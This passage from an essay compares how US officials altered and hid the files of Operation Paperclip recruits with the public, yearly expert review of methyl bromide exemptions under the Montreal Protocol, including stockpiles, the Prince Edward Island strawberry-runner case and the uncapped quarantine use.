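The Army classified von Braun's SS rank, the Nazi records of more than a hundred of his associates and much of what it knew about the camp. East Germany publicised his SS membership in the 1960s, but few people in the West took notice. When he died in 1977, obituaries almost never mentioned even his Nazi Party membership, according to PBS's *Wernher von Braun's Legacy*.

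Justice Department investigators confronted Rudolph with evidence that he had taken part in persecuting prisoners. In 1984 he gave up his US citizenship and returned to Germany rather than contest the case. The department then released records on him, von Braun and the camp. Hunt published "U.S. Cover-up of Nazi Scientists" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 1985, and other journalists and historians worked through newly declassified files at the National Archives.

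The government remained reluctant to publish its own account. In 2006 the Justice Department finished an internal history of its Nazi investigations, which described how officials had got round Truman's order. The department refused to release it in 2009, and after a lawsuit released a version with dozens of pages censored. Former officials leaked the full text to The New York Times in November 2010, according to the National Security Archive (2010), the private research group that had sued.

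Exposure came too late to have much effect on most of the people involved. Rudolph had finished his career in America before he left. Walter Schreiber, who had played a key role in medical experiments on concentration camp prisoners, was an exception. He fled to Argentina in 1952 after a newspaper column described his past, which suggests that earlier publicity could have changed the outcome in other cases.

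### How far the falsification went

Historians agree that the JIOA altered files, but they differ on how widely it did so and who was responsible. Hunt writes that its officers "simply changed the records of those scientists they wanted", removing evidence of war crimes and ardent Nazism, in direct defiance of the president. Boghardt says the JIOA altered security evaluations "in several instances". He also shows that senior generals in Berlin and Washington pressed for controversial recruits, and thinks their conflict with the agents who raised the alarm reflected American policy as a whole.

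Boghardt's account of responsibility seems more convincing. It is hard to see Wev as a rogue officer when the Army's head of intelligence was lobbying the State Department for the same visas. The refusal of Krejci-Graf shows that a bad report could still keep someone out. But "several instances" may understate the problem, because officers did not need to alter a file if they could classify or disregard it. Neither account supports the idea that every recruit was a hidden war criminal.

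Whatever the number, the procedure made falsification easy. The agents in Germany knew the most about a candidate and had little to gain from hiring him, but their findings passed through an agency whose job was to bring him to America. That agency could edit them before the State Department ruled on his visa. Hoover's check was independent, but the FBI's files probably contained little about a factory in Germany. The agents could have provided a more useful safeguard by sending a copy of each original report straight to the State Department. Its officials could then have compared the two versions of Rudolph's report and seen the added word before they let him settle in the country.

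## Methyl bromide: an exemption reviewed every year

Exemptions for methyl bromide, a farm pesticide that damages the ozone layer, were public from the start, unlike the altered Paperclip files, which stayed hidden for more than thirty years. An international committee of experts checked the reasons for the exemptions before governments approved a set number of tonnes.

Growers inject methyl bromide gas about 60 centimetres into the soil before planting to kill weeds, fungi, insects and worms. They cover the ground with plastic, but 50 to 95 per cent of the gas eventually escapes into the air, according to *Methyl Bromide*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The countries in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that destroy ozone, agreed to stop producing and importing methyl bromide from 2005 in developed countries and from 2015 in developing ones. In 1997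 they agreed to exempt "critical" uses.

### The test for a critical use

The test for a critical use is in *Decision IX/6* from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. A use qualifies only if the country asking for the exemption determines that going without methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and that the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that suits the crop and is acceptable for health and the environment.

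Even then, companies may make or import more of the gas only if users have taken every feasible step to reduce use and emissions, existing stocks are insufficient, and the country is making an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them approved.

The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of outside experts, reviews all of this except market disruption, which each country judges for itself. This gap probably matters less than it seems, because a ban is unlikely to disrupt a market much if growers have a good alternative.

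### From the farm to the treaty meeting

An American grower who wanted the gas for 2015 had to apply by 29 August 2012, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. The government reviewed the applications and sent the ones it supported to the Ozone Secretariat as a national nomination. The panel's methyl bromide committee assessed the nomination, and the treaty countries approved an amount at their 2013 meeting. The EPA then had to issue a rule allowing companies to produce or import that amount. Each round took up to three years and usually covered a single year's supply, so growers had to apply again long before they knew the result of their last application.

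In 2024 the committee had 18 members from 15 countries. Members declare their interests every year and try to agree on each recommendation. They can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or ask for more information. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) sets out the committee's standard doses. For strawberries and vegetables with soil diseases, the maximum is 12.5 grams per square metre under plastic film that holds the gas in, and 20 grams without it. If a country asked for 20 tonnes to treat 100 hectares without the film, and had no good reason for not using it, the committee would cut the request to 12.5 tonnes.

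Anyone could follow the process. Countries told the secretariat to post a summary of each nomination online within ten days, including the reasons alternatives would not work. The approved tonnages were also public, and each country with an exemption had to report how much gas it had used and how much it had left.

The table gives figures from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, along with the EPA's figures for the methyl bromide that American companies had left from before the ban. All amounts are in tonnes.

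| Year | US request | US exemption | World exemptions | Old US stock at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 16,050 | 9,974 |
| 2006 | 9,386 | 8,082 | 13,418 | 7,941 |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 9,161 | 6,458 |
| 2008 | 6,415 | 5,356 | 6,990 | 4,271 |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 5,255 | 3,064 |
| 2010 | 3,299 | 3,235 | 3,867 | 1,803 |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 2,343 | 1,249 |
| 2012 | 1,188 | 994 | 1,261 | 627 |
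| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 611 | 357 |
| 2014 | 442 | 442 | 484 | 158 |
| 2015 | 377 | 377 | 745 | no figure |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 658 | no figure |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 | 290 | no figure |

The world total rose in 2015 because the ban took effect in developing countries that year and some of them received exemptions. It then fell to 53 tonnes in 2023 and 2.85 tonnes in 2025. The last American exemption, for 2016, covered strawberry growers in California and producers of dry-cured pork.

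### The fight over the first exemptions

Countries could not agree on the first exemptions at their 2003 meeting and had to hold an extra meeting in Montreal in March 2004. The United States eventually received an exemption for 2005 equal to 37 per cent of the amount it had used in 1991. PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides, objected that countries had already reduced their use to 30 per cent of 1991 levels, so the American request would raise consumption. Britain's environment minister told Parliament that excessive critical uses should not phase the chemical back in (Hansard, 2004).

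Brazil warned that large requests could undermine developing countries' efforts to stop using the gas. The United States wanted exemptions that lasted several years, while the European Union wanted the amounts to fall every year. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004), the meeting allowed exemptions only for 2005 and set two limits for each country, one on how much its growers could use and one on how much new gas its companies could produce or import. The United States' limit on new gas was 7,659 tonnes, or about 30 per cent of the baseline. This was lower than its limit on use, so American growers had to take the rest from stocks.

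The review was weakest in its handling of stocks. At the end of 2004 American companies held 12,994 tonnes, more than the US exemption for 2005. Under the 1997 test, countries should have permitted new production only if stocks were insufficient, yet American companies acquired another 7,613 tonnes for critical uses in 2005. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, urged countries to count the stocks before granting any exemptions. Negotiators instead removed a mention of stockpiles from the preamble to one of the meeting's decisions.

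The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel notes that the stocks are private property, that trade needs some reserve, and that owners may be holding gas for other countries or for uses outside the ban. These are reasons not to count every tonne, and they justify keeping a reserve, but the American stock would have lasted critical users about 16 months.

Countries also argued about cost. The test required alternatives to be "economically feasible" without defining the term, so the committee asked the 2004 meeting for a definition. The meeting told each country to describe its own method of calculating feasibility, and told the panel to base its assessment on that method. This gave applicants a lot of influence over the result. The committee also told the meeting that it gave countries "the benefit of the doubt" when it could not verify their information.

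The California Strawberry Commission, which represents growers, asked the meeting to adjust its proposed exemption to help growers switch to other fumigants. An organic farmers' group replied that the finances of individual farmers could not matter more than human health or the environment. But the 1997 decision did allow cost to be considered. Farmers gain little from a substitute that would put them out of business, though they also have a strong incentive to exaggerate its cost.

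### Strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island

The last exemption in the world went to a grower on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada who raises strawberry runners, the young plants that fruit farms buy. The soil has to be free of disease because one infected nursery can infect many farms. Canada received 6.8 tonnes for the island's runners in 2005.

One possible replacement was chloropicrin, another fumigant that Canada allows for runners in other provinces. The island's government would not permit chloropicrin alone, because islanders drink groundwater from under sandy soil. It did allow the grower's usual product, which is one-third chloropicrin and two-thirds methyl bromide, because more than 30 years of use had caused no known contamination. Groundwater tests since 2015 had found neither chemical. The committee pointed to evidence like this and thought chloropicrin could work, but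 it could not overrule the province. Canada's exemption for the runners stayed at 5.261 tonnes from 2011 to 2020.

The grower could also raise the plants without soil. Canada had argued that one such system, using plastic tunnels, would replace no more than 4 per cent of the methyl bromide and would raise costs significantly. In its application for 2022, it estimated that another system, with bags of growing material in a greenhouse, could reduce the use of the gas by 45 per cent if the plants grew equally well. The grower then lowered the cost per plant. By 2024 Canada accepted that the higher costs of growing indoors no longer justified a delay, and according to the estimates the grower could recover the cost of the greenhouses by 2031.

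Canada asked for 2.85 tonnes for 2025, enough to treat about 14 hectares at the planned dose. The committee recommended the full amount, and the treaty countries approved it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* records Canada's commitment not to apply for 2026. No country has submitted a nomination since, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026).

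Canada's cost argument may well have been sound in the early years, and the review was useful because Canada had to keep defending that argument as the alternative got cheaper. But the review also had limits, since the committee accepted a provincial ban as a reason for an exemption even though it doubted the ban was necessary, and the change took two decades.

### The exemption without a limit

The treaty also exempts quarantine and pre-shipment uses. Quarantine fumigation keeps particular pests, such as beetles in imported logs, out of places where they could do damage. Pre-shipment fumigation treats goods in the 21 days before export to meet official requirements. Countries report the total amount of gas they use for these purposes, but there is no cap, and they do not have to apply for it or show that they have no alternative.

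The tonnage has fallen much less. Reported use averaged nearly 11,000 tonnes a year from 1995 to 2007 and reached 12,207 tonnes in 2006, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That was slightly less than the critical-use exemptions for that year. The Ozone Secretariat (2024) later described use as roughly constant at about 10,000 tonnes a year for more than 20 years, although it fell to 8,126 tonnes in 2022. Use was 7,968 tonnes in 2023, about 150 times the critical-use exemptions for that year, and about 8,000 tonnes in 2024.

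The category also lets governments avoid the review. The United States is the only country that counts treating plant nursery soil as quarantine, and in 2009 it reported using up to 1,476 tonnes for this purpose. Canada had to justify its few tonnes for the island's strawberry nursery every year, while American nurseries whose use counted as quarantine could fumigate their soil without asking the treaty countries. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel believes this use has since declined, but it has no accurate figures.

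Some of the remaining use is probably hard to replace, because an importing country may accept only methyl bromide and a few surviving insects can start an infestation. Trade has also grown, and the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) cites preliminary data suggesting that use per unit of trade may have fallen. But the committee estimates that available alternatives could replace 30 to 40 per cent of the gas used for quarantine and pre-shipment, mostly in pre-shipment work.

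New Zealand cut this use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024, after stricter limits on exposure made fumigation more expensive. Exporters stripped the bark from logs, used other gases, and captured methyl bromide after fumigation instead of releasing it. Part of the reduction only moved the use abroad, because some shipments are now treated with methyl bromide on arrival in India.

### What brought the tonnage down

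The review rarely reduced requests by much. From 2005 to 2016 the United States asked for about 47,600 tonnes and received about 41,900, a cut of 12 per cent. Its annual requests fell by 98 per cent over the same period, so most of the decline in the amounts it received came from smaller requests.

Better alternatives explain much of this. The United States requested 2,876 tonnes of methyl bromide for tomatoes for 2005 and only 11 tonnes for 2013. Its request for strawberries fell less, from 2,469 tonnes to 610. Both crops went through the same review, so the difference probably reflects how well the substitutes worked and whether local rules allowed them. Within a few years, vegetable growers in the south-eastern states covered more than 20,000 hectares with plastic film that traps gas. The film reduced how much methyl bromide they needed and made other fumigants work better at low doses.

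Governments' own choices also mattered, and the review evidently let countries move at very different speeds. The European Union received exemptions for 4,393 tonnes for 2005 and 245 tonnes for 2008, then stopped asking, eight years before the last American exemption. Spain's last request for strawberry fruit covered 2007. California's soils and pesticide rules differ from Spain's, so this comparison cannot show that American growers could have stopped as early.

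The comparison with quarantine use suggests that the review still mattered. Substitutes existed for much of that use too, but no one had to prove each year that they would not work, and the total fell by only about a quarter from its earlier average. The figures are not enough to separate the effects of the two causes exactly. Most likely, alternatives made it possible to give up the gas, and the need to reapply gave growers and governments a reason to develop and adopt them. Growers also knew that a request larger than the previous year's would be hard to defend, because the committee used the previous exemption as its starting point.

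The decline in exemptions also overstates how fast American growers changed their methods. Between the end of 2004 and the end of 2014, companies ran down their old stocks by about 12,800 tonnes, equal to almost a third of the exemptions over those ten years. Some of this gas went to approved uses. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel warns that a smaller exemption is not direct evidence that growers have adopted a new method when they can use old stock instead.

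### Counting the gas and checking its use

Parts of the system worked only because methyl bromide is easy to track. A small number of factories make it, and officials can measure how much a country produces, imports and exports. They could therefore limit production as well as use, compare requests with stocks, and calculate how much a field needed from its area and a standard dose.

Scientists can also check the reports against measurements of the air. Concentrations of the gas fell as countries phased out its use on farms, but the decline slowed or stopped after 2019. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, researchers have found unexplained emissions of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year in China, and recent surveys have found uses that countries had neither reported nor exempted.

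The same cylinder of methyl bromide can treat logs at a port or soil on a farm, and an inspector cannot tell which by weighing it, so someone has to check the purpose separately. The panel says many countries still confuse quarantine with pre-shipment uses.

Besides the parts that depended on counting, the system required a country to give written reasons for an exemption, show that it was looking for a substitute, and submit its claims to experts from other countries. If the country did nothing, its exemption ran out at the end of the year.
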